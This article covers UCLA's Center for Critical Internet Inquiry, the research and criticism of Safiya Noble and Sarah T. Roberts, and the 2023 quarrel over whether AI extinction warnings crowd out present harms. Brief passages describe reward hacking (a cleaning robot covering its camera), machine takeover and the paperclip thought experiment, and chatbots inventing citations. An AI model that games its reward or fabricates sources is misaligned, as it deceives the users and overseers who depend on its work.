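# Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and UCLA's C2i2 on the AI industry and warnings of AI extinction

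## C2i2, its founders, and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2) is a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, that studies how internet companies and their products affect society, especially people with little power. Two professors, Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, founded it in 2019. Both are critics of the technology industry. A 2023 *Rolling Stone* feature that profiled Noble is part of a wider argument about whether warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity draw attention away from the harm it already does. Most of the people in that argument come from one of two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety.

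### The centre and its founders

Safiya Noble and Sarah T. Roberts both earned doctorates in library and information science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to their profiles from the UCLA School of Education and Information Studies. They wrote together before the centre existed, including a 2016 chapter on Google Glass, a wearable computer. Noble is best known for *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book on racism and sexism in commercial search engines. Roberts studies the paid work of screening what users post online, which she named commercial content moderation. Companies often give this work to low-paid contractors.

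In November 2019, the founders explained the centre's purpose in *FPO Initiative*. Roberts and Noble (2019) wrote that the public wanted a say in how digital technology develops but had few ways of getting one, and that legislators often did not understand the systems well enough to act on its behalf. C2i2 would supply research to both. The founders rejected "ostensibly value-free studies of technology" and said they would examine harm to marginalised people, including what they called "technological redlining", a term derived from the American practice of refusing loans and services to Black neighbourhoods. The Luce Foundation, which paid for the centre's first graduate fellowships, describes a more academic aim of building up a young field in which humanists and social scientists study the internet critically, as a social force.

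Private foundations have paid for much of this. In November 2019 the Knight Foundation gave $3.5 million for research on internet governance, but C2i2 received only part of it. UCLA Department of African American Studies' *UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry Supported by The Knight Foundation* (2019) describes a study spread over 22 institutions. The largest known award to the centre itself was $2.9 million from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, on 13 August 2020. It was given to set up a Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power under Noble and Roberts, as MyNewsLA reported in *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020). In January 2021 the Archewell Foundation of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex gave money for work on the harm that internet technologies do to vulnerable communities. *UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry Collaborates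 with Archewell Foundation*, the university's announcement, gives no amount. The Ford Foundation added $400,000 in core support from October 2021 to September 2023.

Noble and Roberts no longer run the centre together. Noble was co-director from 2019 to 2021, according to her UCLA profile, and the university now lists Roberts as faculty director. Noble is still co-director of the Minderoo Initiative, according to the *About* page of her website. It is hard to judge from outside how active C2i2 is today. UCLA Gender Studies' *Current Projects* lists it with four initiatives, but by July 2026 the centre's home page had shrunk to a one-sentence description and an email address. Neglected web pages are weak evidence about research, though, and the Ford money was still arriving well after the centre's news had become sparse.

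In 2022 Noble founded a separate centre at UCLA, the Center on Race and Digital Justice. It has almost certainly been renamed the Center on Resilience and Digital Justice, since the founder, director and initials are the same, though UCLA seems not to have announced the change. UCLA DataX's *UCLA Awarded $300,000 State Grant to Launch Public Interest Technology Pathways* (2026), a release dated 26 June, uses the new name and lists Noble as founder and faculty director. Her own website also uses the new name, but her UCLA profile still has the old one. The Heising-Simons Foundation (2024) was already shortening the earlier name to CRDJ.

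### Two fields and two public texts

Democracy Fund, an American grant-maker, describes Noble's newer centre in *Center on Race and Digital Justice* as developing solutions to "the existential threats posed by unregulated technology products and practices". In the dispute over AI, "existential" usually refers more narrowly to the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

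Existential risk is a leading concern in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control as AI becomes more capable. Much of the field's daily work is on more modest problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system trained to maximise a score raises it without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess could earn them by covering its camera. AI ethics is the study of discrimination, exploitation and other injustice involving AI systems, mostly those already in use. A typical problem is lack of recourse, as when a program turns down an application for a loan or a benefit and the applicant cannot find out why or contest the decision.

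The fields also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They say that when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely to suspect that the system has absorbed an old inequality and is spreading it.

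Two public texts brought the question of existential risk to a much wider audience in 2023. The first was the pause letter, released on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its reasons included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation, as well as extinction. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on sale. It proposed measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, and said that it also cared about present harms such as discrimination.

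The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists, and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to *FLI open letter*, a post on an effective altruism forum. Pranksters added some false names in the first days, after the text leaked early. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

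The second text, the extinction statement, came from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They ask for no particular law or action, which may be why the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technology. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and also called it crucial to address the damage that AI was already doing.

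### How far apart the fields are

Both texts drew angry replies from people in AI ethics, and anyone who followed the news that year could have taken the two fields for open enemies. In their research papers they mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no such conferences of its own, so the other 1,780 came from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. (Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, had signed the extinction statement.)

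They gave every paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields in one framework. They then sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high (3 or above) or low.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
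|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | about 3,370 | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. The rarest group is radical confrontation, in which papers try to discredit the other side. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to fall into this group. Some of these ethics papers argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes machines that work far better than the ones on sale.

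A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of them themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups, and 100 picked at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they differed from the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the first figures are the better guide to the model's reliability because the revised human scores were no longer independent of it.

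These errors affect the small groups most. If one in twenty of the papers the model labelled disengaged were actually engaged, the number of engaged papers would double, but the disengaged share would only fall to around 91%. So the finding that most papers don't engage with the other field looks solid, while a figure such as 32 is a rough estimate. The finding that confrontation comes mainly from ethics also calls for caution, because the collection leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where people in AI safety do much of their arguing.

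"Disengagement" is also too strong a word for what the scores show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can also score low because the other field is irrelevant to its topic. A paper on how a robot explores its surroundings, for example, has little reason to discuss racial bias. Moreover, 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers mention the other field in passing and still count as disengaged. The two fields also share several subjects, including how to explain a model's decisions, how to test models properly and whose values a system should follow.

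Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and linked people who had written a paper together in a network. Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other in five steps along the links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

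That gap is real but not enormous, and Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people is weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the quarrel. The labels are also crude, since a single keyword from the other field's list was enough to make an author "mixed", and just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network were labelled that way.

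### Where C2i2 belongs

People who write about this dispute usually group C2i2 with AI ethics. This is partly fair, since Noble co-wrote a chapter on justice and fairness for an Oxford handbook of AI ethics, and the centre shares the field's concern with discrimination. But C2i2 studies the internet industry as a whole. In 2019, Roberts and Noble set out its lines of research, which were content moderation, harassment, consumer protection on platforms, the effects of social media on vulnerable groups and the spread of always-on devices. They mentioned artificial intelligence once, in a parenthesis, as one of several examples of digital technology. When Roberts spoke of risk at the launch of the Minderoo Initiative in 2020, she meant "the risks we collectively run if the powers of big technology continue unabated".

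The two surveys of research papers probably missed most of this work because they drew mostly on AI conferences and safety laboratories, while Noble and Roberts publish mainly in books and in library and media studies journals.

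## What Noble and Roberts hold against the AI industry

Few people thought of search engines or content moderation as AI when Noble and Roberts began to study them. Each found that companies presented their systems as neutral machinery, when in fact those systems depended on commercial choices and, in the case of moderation, on hidden human labour. They now make much the same complaint about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

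### The searches for "Black girls"

Noble (2018) traces *Algorithms of Oppression* to 2009, when a friend told her to see what came up when she googled "black girls". She got pornography. A year or two later (the book gives both autumn 2010 and spring 2011), she searched the same words while looking for something to amuse her stepdaughter and some of the girl's cousins, and again got a page of pornography, with the children a few feet away. She kept collecting searches until 2016 and found that Google sexualised Latina and Asian girls too, though she had never typed "porn" or "sex". In 2025 she recalled on *My Robot Teacher*, a podcast about AI in education, that a search for "white girls" was more likely to bring up white dresses.

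Noble rejects the idea that the results simply reflected public taste. Public taste might explain why people who search for pornography get it, but not why pornography crowded out everything else about Black girls when nobody had asked for it. Her explanation starts with money. Google is an advertising company, and businesses that can spend heavily on adverts and on optimising their pages to rank highly have the best chance of being seen. A minority can't outspend the pornography industry, or outnumber the majority whose clicks also affect the ranking. Users tend to assume that the first results are the most popular or credible.

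The rest of Noble's explanation is historical. She argues that the stereotype of Black women as hypersexual was politically useful. Once governments had outlawed the transatlantic slave trade, slaveholders depended on births to renew their workforce, and the stereotype helped to make what they did to Black women look normal. The entertainment industry later made billions from the same image. By the time Google's engineers were ranking web pages, the stereotype was so familiar that nobody thought to test for it, and Google employed few Black women and few people who had studied this history.

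Noble's screenshots are good evidence that the results appeared. She wrote about the searches in *Bitch* magazine in 2012. About five months later, she reports in an extract from the book in *Time*, Google changed its algorithm and the pornography dropped in the rankings. She doesn't claim credit for the change, but it suggests that Google could have prevented the results. It is harder to establish that advertising caused them, because Google keeps its ranking formula secret and the top result on the page she analysed was unpaid.

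The problem also persisted for years in a part of Google that does deal directly with advertisers. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, typed "Black girls" into the Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to buy. Google's own filter classed 203 of the 435 suggestions as "adult ideas", and many of the others also led to pornography. "White girls" returned no suggestions. Google removed the terms and said that its filter had failed, but didn't explain why the results for the two phrases differed.

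LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornography companies had been better than people writing for young Black women at producing pages that Google could associate with the phrase. Her explanation fits much of what Noble says about money and visibility, but it is simpler because it doesn't require Google to gain anything from racism in particular. Neglect would be enough to explain the results, and it is the safer charge on the evidence.

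Noble describes her searches as "only a handful", chosen to illustrate a problem. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, a 2021 paper on image search, classes her method as qualitative content analysis, which can show what a set of results means but not how common such results are. Later researchers have run controlled audits. In *Finding the white male* (2024), 20 automated users made the same political searches on Google Images in each of eleven countries, and the researchers coded up to 50 pictures per search. Women were under-represented on every measure. This supports Noble's general claim that search results are skewed, but it concerns pictures of politicians and gives little evidence for or against her explanation.

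### The workers behind the screen

Roberts interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019), her book on commercial content moderation, according to a review by Akgul (2019). Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) reports that some worked in Silicon Valley and others in the Philippines, where she met a group of them at a coffee shop in Metro Manila. The Social Science Research Council says that more than 100,000 people do this work and that moderators sometimes handle thousands of items a day.

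Social media firms kept these workers at a distance. At a company the book calls MegaTech, an outside contractor hired and managed the moderators, and MegaTech didn't invite them to its Christmas party, according to a summary by getAbstract. MegaTech sent pornography and spam to workers in India, who might delete an American family's beach photograph because people in it wore bikinis. Roberts uses such mistakes to argue that rules for the whole world came from a small, rich and racially uniform part of California. Her interviews show in detail what the work is like and why users hear so little about it, but they can't establish what proportion of moderators it injures.

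Companies have often presented automation as the solution. Roberts accepts that machines are good at tasks such as catching spam, but she thinks a fully automatic system would be a mistake because a person has to judge the context. *The "Lie Factory"* (Fung, 2023), a profile in a UCLA magazine, gives her example of a video of a bleeding, distressed child. A program meant to protect children could detect the blood and distress and delete the video, even if the people who posted it were trying to expose wartime atrocities.

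The technical part of this argument has weakened, because current models can take account of a caption or a location far better than the filters Roberts had in mind. But someone still has to set the rules and hear the appeals. Automation also creates work, since moderators' decisions help train the systems that are supposed to replace them.

Language models need similar labour. In Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023), the presenter Emily Chang spoke with Noble and two former technology workers. Chang raised the accusation that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI's chief technology officer had told her that the company chose the contractor for its safety standards and had since stopped using it. Noble replied that hiring through contractors was a trick borrowed from the fashion industry. She still brings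 up the Kenyan workers when she teaches students about AI.

### From search results to chatbots

Roberts told Fung that ChatGPT was "a big lie factory". She became interested in chatbots when people began to suggest using them for content moderation. Before ChatGPT was widely used, she asked it for important academic works in her field. Its list began with a real book by a colleague, but she didn't recognise about 90% of the rest. The journals and publishers were real, and one author who kept appearing was called Roberts, with the wrong first initial. She looked up one article by its volume, issue and page numbers and found that it didn't exist.

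Noble tried something similar within a day of getting access and also received invented citations. Some listed co-authors who she knew disliked each other. Neither test was systematic, and a work that Roberts didn't recognise may still have existed. Chatbots can also now search the web and link to what they find. The tests still illustrate a problem, though, since both women caught the errors only because they were experts. A student with the same list would have had little reason to doubt it.

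Noble thinks chatbots are worse than search engines in one respect. A search engine at least shows a list of competing pages, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer in a human-sounding voice. Because it handles easy questions well, people learn to trust it with hard ones. Roberts calls the appearance of neutrality "the insidious part".

Noble's figure for how reliable models are is doubtful. In late 2025 she told Wakelee-Lynch, in *The Questions For AI*, that they were "a little bit more than 50 percent reliable", according to the latest research, which she didn't name. She may have meant a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published that October, in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of some 3,000 answers to questions about the news. But many of those problems concerned sourcing, and only 20% of the answers had major errors of accuracy.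 No single percentage could describe language models in general, because the score depends heavily on the model and the question, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Noble has a deeper objection that better accuracy would not remove. She said on *My Robot Teacher* that if she could rewrite parts of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would make it clearer that nobody can "de-bias technology" and that trying is probably not worthwhile. Every system reflects choices about what matters, and those choices look different from one country to another. She would rather ask what a system is biased towards, which could be profit or civil rights. Her claim that technology cannot be de-biased is stronger than the one about search. It is convincing for questions of value, such as which image should represent a profession, but when a program misidentifies Black faces more often than white ones,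 those are factual errors, and engineers can reduce them.

### Who pays and who benefits

Roberts expects AI to devalue jobs rather than simply abolish them, because a machine that does passable work gives employers a reason to pay people less for doing it well. AI's bogus citations and dull prose may not prevent this if companies decide to tolerate them. Noble similarly defends the Luddites as workers who understood what new machines would do to skilled work.

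Noble also argues that the public pays for the industry's research and then has to find out whether its products are safe. Government grants fund risky early research in university laboratories that work with technology companies, and the companies keep the profits. On the podcast she added that Silicon Valley had for the most part not paid taxes. That is wrong if she meant it literally, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded nearly $20 billion in income tax for 2024. Her complaint that firms have moved profits abroad to pay less tax is better supported.

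Noble's best-known environmental claim is weaker still. She said the last study she had seen found that one prompt was like pouring eight glasses of water on the ground. One of the hosts, the mathematician Taiyo Inoue, replied that he had seen "wildly varying" estimates and didn't know the true figure. Estimates do vary widely. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, not counting the water that power stations use. A year earlier the *Washington Post*, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated that a 100-word email written by GPT-4 used just over half a litre. Eight glasses come to about two litres, roughly four times the higher estimate and more than 7,000 times the lower one. Noble's objection to data centres that pollute poor neighbourhoods, as she says is happening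 in Memphis, doesn't depend on the figure.

Inoue then asked about the benefits of AI, citing AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. Noble conceded that such uses might have value, but asked how they would lead to healthcare for everyone. She compared AlphaFold to the Manhattan Project, as brilliant science whose makers took no responsibility for what it did to the public. The comparison is strained, since knowing a protein's structure doesn't threaten people the way a nuclear weapon does. Her question about access is fair, but it is mostly about American healthcare and applies to any new drug.

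Noble was no more enthusiastic in 2026. At a Stanford panel that year, according to the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, she said that AI was particularly helpful for writing code, but that the people who code, mostly men, had an inflated idea of its usefulness elsewhere. "What is the point of any of it?" she asked. Roberts is less sweeping. She told Fung that "of course there are positive applications" and that she welcomed its use in cancer research.

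### What they want instead

Roberts mainly wants AI companies to take more time before releasing products. She complained in 2023 that the whole world had become the tester of products that needed a longer trial, and she called for "friction" that would allow outsiders to evaluate them first. Fung compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug is safe before they sell it. The comparison suits what Roberts was asking for, but it would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a pill, because a drug has a stated purpose to test it against and people use chatbots for almost anything. Roberts's answer to such difficulties is that regulators who make mistakes, as some people say the European Union's do, are better than regulators who do nothing.

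Noble would go further. "I think there are a lot of types of AI that should be abolished", she told Bloomberg, meaning those that have proved harmful and whose makers promise what they can't deliver. She gave no list, but she ridiculed a plan to predict who would commit the next mass shooting. She also said that software that predicts which students will graduate in four years would have failed her, since she worked 30 hours a week to get through college. These examples make a good case against using statistics about groups to decide what a particular person may do. They don't show which types of AI should be kept, and Noble has also said that she isn't convinced AI can be used for good at all.

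Noble wants legal remedies for people whom a product has already harmed. Her example is someone who can't get a job because Google shows false information about them. They can file a request to remove it, but the request joins hundreds of thousands of others. She wants companies to be liable and injured people to be able to go to court, with new civil rights laws behind them and judges who understand the technology. In 2021 she expected American states to lead. They have had mixed success, and the moderator of the Stanford panel described how Colorado had weakened a bill on testing AI for bias. By late 2025 Noble was placing some of her hopes in private lawsuits against chatbot companies, and in workers who might press their pension funds to sell shares in surveillance firms.

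### Why "AI ethics" is an awkward label

Noble is suspicious of the phrase "AI ethics", though much of this criticism would fit under it. At a 2021 panel held by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, she asked why companies had adopted the words "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency" but not "oppression" or "civil and human rights abuses". She said the first set of words let a company keep talking about its algorithm and avoid talking about taxes, inequality or what happens to rents when it moves into a city. She compared the result to greenwashing by oil companies. She also objects to "ethics" because she sees it as a matter of personal morality with no legal force.

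She recalled that some early fairness researchers had asked how to spread the chance of harm randomly across the population, so that it didn't fall mainly on African Americans. A system that achieved this would pass a statistical test while harming just as many people. The journalist Karen Hao, who had investigated Facebook for nine months, told the same panel that a policy team there understood fairness as equal treatment of conservative and liberal users. When tools for detecting misinformation affected more conservatives than liberals, the company held them back because it considered them unfair.

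Noble was equally scornful when Google announced an ethical AI team. She told Bloomberg she had wondered whether someone was playing a joke on her, because people who had long denied that their products did harm were now in charge of dealing with that harm. Yet Timnit Gebru, who sat beside her in that interview, had helped to lead the team. Noble had offered Gebru support when she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. (Google says Gebru resigned.) Noble distrusts companies to judge themselves, but she doesn't distrust everyone they employ to do it.

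Le Bui and Noble (2020) make the academic version of the argument in *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Oxford handbook of AI ethics. They question whether fairness and ethics programmes can solve the problems that gave rise to them. They hold that no data can be unbiased, because there is no neutral state for it to come from, and that the field should study how AI helps elites concentrate wealth. They point to community groups that have campaigned, with growing success, against facial recognition and predictive software. Noble and Roberts (2020) wrote about the direction of internet research in *Transforming the Culture*, published in a bulletin read by data engineers.

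The justice Noble argues for still requires some of the work she criticises. Anyone who sues over a discriminatory algorithm has to show that it treats groups differently, and fairness researchers have developed ways to measure this. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, cites Le Bui and Noble in an essay on justice and agrees that the moral qualities of an algorithm depend on the social system around it. An engineer who examined only the model would therefore miss part of what makes it just or unjust.

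## The Rolling Stone feature and the argument that extinction warnings displace present harms

In August 2023 *Rolling Stone* brought Noble's criticisms to a general audience. Lorena O'Neil's *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* (2023) profiled her and four other women who had criticised AI years before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini are computer scientists who have studied bias in face-analysis software. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, led a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter. Seeta Peña Gangadharan, of the London School of Economics, studies how automated systems affect poor and marginalised communities.

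The feature's best-measured evidence comes from a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The feature also covers people whom police arrested because face-recognition software had matched them to somebody else. The study didn't measure errors in matching faces to a police database, but its results make the arrests less surprising.

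O'Neil also writes about the Kenyan workers who screened disturbing material for ChatGPT. When Gebru appeared with Noble on Bloomberg in July 2023, she said they had shared a panel with one of these workers, a man named Richard, who described his trauma. According to Gebru, machine-generated material could be harder to bear than real material, because he went home wondering whether people actually did such things.

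The passage on Noble describes her advertising career and the searches that led to *Algorithms of Oppression*. It also reports her suspicion that Google trained its AI on text from Google Books, its project to scan the collections of large libraries. Google disputed this. Her suspicion is reasonable, since a company that builds language systems has an obvious use for millions of books, but it is still a suspicion, and her work on search does not depend on it.

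O'Neil mentions neither C2i2 nor Roberts, so the feature is evidence of Noble's views but not of the centre's. The harshest remarks about "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, come from Chowdhury and O'Neil, not Noble.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, another computer scientist. In 2020 they wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned about the energy the models consume, the prejudices they absorb from their training text and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company wouldn't meet her conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. In December Google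 replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

Relations between Gebru and Google had been bad for some time. Gebru told Bloomberg that she had backed a staff walkout two months after she arrived, and that she would join Mitchell's meetings with human resources to complain about discrimination. Shortly before she lost her job, she tweeted about whistleblower protection. Google dismissed Mitchell too, in February 2021.

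### The exchange with Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton worked at Google throughout the dispute. He left in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI. On 2 May, Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton said they had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to speak out after leaving. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

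O'Neil objected to this ranking because AI was already harming the people Gebru was worried about. Hinton replied that he did think the possibility that smarter machines might replace us was a graver threat to humanity than biased AI, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action. These views are consistent, since a less serious problem can need attention sooner.

Hinton's answer doesn't address the complaint about his own conduct. Mitchell told a reporter she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's removal (Fortune, 2023). She called it a privilege to be able to skip over present harms. Meredith Whittaker, who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, helped organise Google staff against a Pentagon contract and says the company forced her out. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith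 Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said she never saw Hinton at a rally. She answered his remark that it is easier to speak after leaving by saying, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." These are fair complaints about how Hinton treated his colleagues, but they have no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

### Noble on the pause letter

Hinton didn't sign the pause letter, because he thought that if Americans stopped working on AI, people in China would carry on. On Bloomberg, Gebru called the letter "unhinged" and said it had confused people, some of whom congratulated her on getting what she wanted. In Noble's view, the signers "just want to slow down" so that they can catch up with the companies ahead of them, and they present AI as something magical for the same reason.

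The charge fits Elon Musk quite well. As Gebru pointed out, he was promoting his own AI system, TruthGPT, soon after he signed. But it poorly explains why academics such as Bengio and Russell signed, since they weren't trying to beat OpenAI to market, and Noble gave no evidence about the thousands of other signatories.

Noble was kinder to people frightened by the talk of doom. When the presenter asked the three guests what they would tell those people, the answer was "They're not wrong." In the machine-made transcript, this line is under a speaker label shared by several voices, but Noble continues directly from it, so she probably said it or agreed with it. She explained that people sense they are about to lose something. Her examples were students who no longer learn by writing, and voters and parents who can't get reliable information.

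Noble said she was kept up at night by the data that phones collect and the predictions that close off people's opportunities. She described software that predicts which students will succeed as mundane and "not part of the doomsday machine". These harms are not extinction, but she does fear lasting damage. She warned of "a type of global inequality that will be very hard to come back from", which is closer than most complaints about biased software to the permanent losses that worry people in AI safety.

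### The displacement argument, premise by premise

Critics of extinction warnings seldom set out the displacement argument in full. Put together from what several of them have said, it goes like this:

1. AI already does serious harm, mostly to people with little power.
2. The public, funders and lawmakers can deal with only so much at once.
3. Warnings of extinction use up attention, money and lawmaking that would otherwise go to present harms.
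4. Many of the people who give these warnings profit from them.
5. The predicted catastrophe has nothing like the same evidence behind it.

The conclusion is that extinction should have a much smaller place in public debate. The claims that attention is scarce and that the warnings use it up are enough to show that displacement happens, but not that it is a mistake. If extinction were likely, it would deserve a great deal of attention even at the expense of other problems, so the argument also depends on the claim about weak evidence. The claim about profit isn't strictly necessary, but it is a reason to distrust the people giving the warnings.

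Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that AI does harm now, and Hinton accepts that it does. Noble has built her career on making that point. On Bloomberg, she cited the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's argument that predictive algorithms make life better for people who are already doing well and worse for people who aren't.

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at UCLA, made the claim about limited attention in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a discussion with Hendrix (2024). She said that policymakers who invite people to talk about speculative risks lose time they could spend on problems whose solutions can already be tested. Her example was AI that helps someone make a bioweapon. Governments might spend years preventing an attack that would never have happened. But the absence of an attack wouldn't show that they had wasted their time, because their precautions might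 have prevented one.

Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. "How much oxygen is that taking up?" he asked. It is a good question, but to answer it one would also need to know what the fellows work on and what the congressional offices would have done without them.

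Others have made the charge of distraction more directly. Soon after the pause letter came out, Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety, as saying that the letter ignored the harm companies like OpenAI had already done. Bender was more worried about the concentration of power, damage to the supply of reliable information and the waste of energy. The letter's first citation was to the paper she and Gebru had written, though no part of that paper is mainly about AI becoming too powerful. Whittaker thinks Hinton's alarm distracts people from the control a handful of corporations have over the technology. Noble is not on record as saying that extinction warnings use up attention. Her remark about catching up comes close, but it concerns why people signed the letter rather than its effect on public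 debate.

Besides accusing the signers of wanting to catch up, she told Bloomberg that it was profitable for companies to look socially responsible. Later writers have applied this point to frightening claims about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses an alarming story about GPT-4 from its system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI's version of the story left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The magazine suggests that such stories are the best advertising a company could have.

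That is a sound reason to check a company's stories, but it is easy to take too far. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust". If a warning counts as marketing and silence would count as a cover-up, nothing a company said could be evidence against the theory. The theory also doesn't explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell.

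Whittaker is the bluntest about the evidence, telling Fast Company that the threat was "largely kind of made up" and that nothing suggested large models had "the spark of consciousness". But the usual argument for the risk doesn't require consciousness. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, retold in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a machine built to make paperclips kills people because it needs resources for more paperclips. It is indifferent to them and need not be aware of anything. Noble has not weighed the evidence for extinction in any known statement, and Roberts has made no known comment on these warnings.

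### Privilege and the word "existential"

Some critics add that doomers fear the wrong things because they are comfortable. Chowdhury argues this in the *Rolling Stone* feature. Whittaker is harsher: she heard Hinton's remark on CNN as a rich man saying that present harms did not threaten him, while a superintelligent machine might mean that "men like me would not be the most powerful entities in the world".

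Comfort probably affects which dangers people notice, and it may help explain which ones wealthy donors pay to study. But the reason someone is afraid doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Hinton would presumably give the answer he gave CNN when asked about rogue nations, that if machines took over, "we're all in the same boat".

Whittaker also objects to reserving the word "existential" for human extinction. She found it "stunning" that anyone could deny that word to harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. Some of those harms do threaten lives. On Bloomberg, former Pinterest manager Ifeoma Ozoma mentioned algorithms that influence the care that Black patients with kidney disease receive. But a threat to one person's existence differs in scale from a threat to everyone's, even if the same word describes both. Extinction would also kill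 the people Whittaker wants to protect. Her complaint has more force against Hinton's tone, because "not as existentially serious" is a cold way to describe something that could lead to a patient's death.

### Ahmed's study of AI safety

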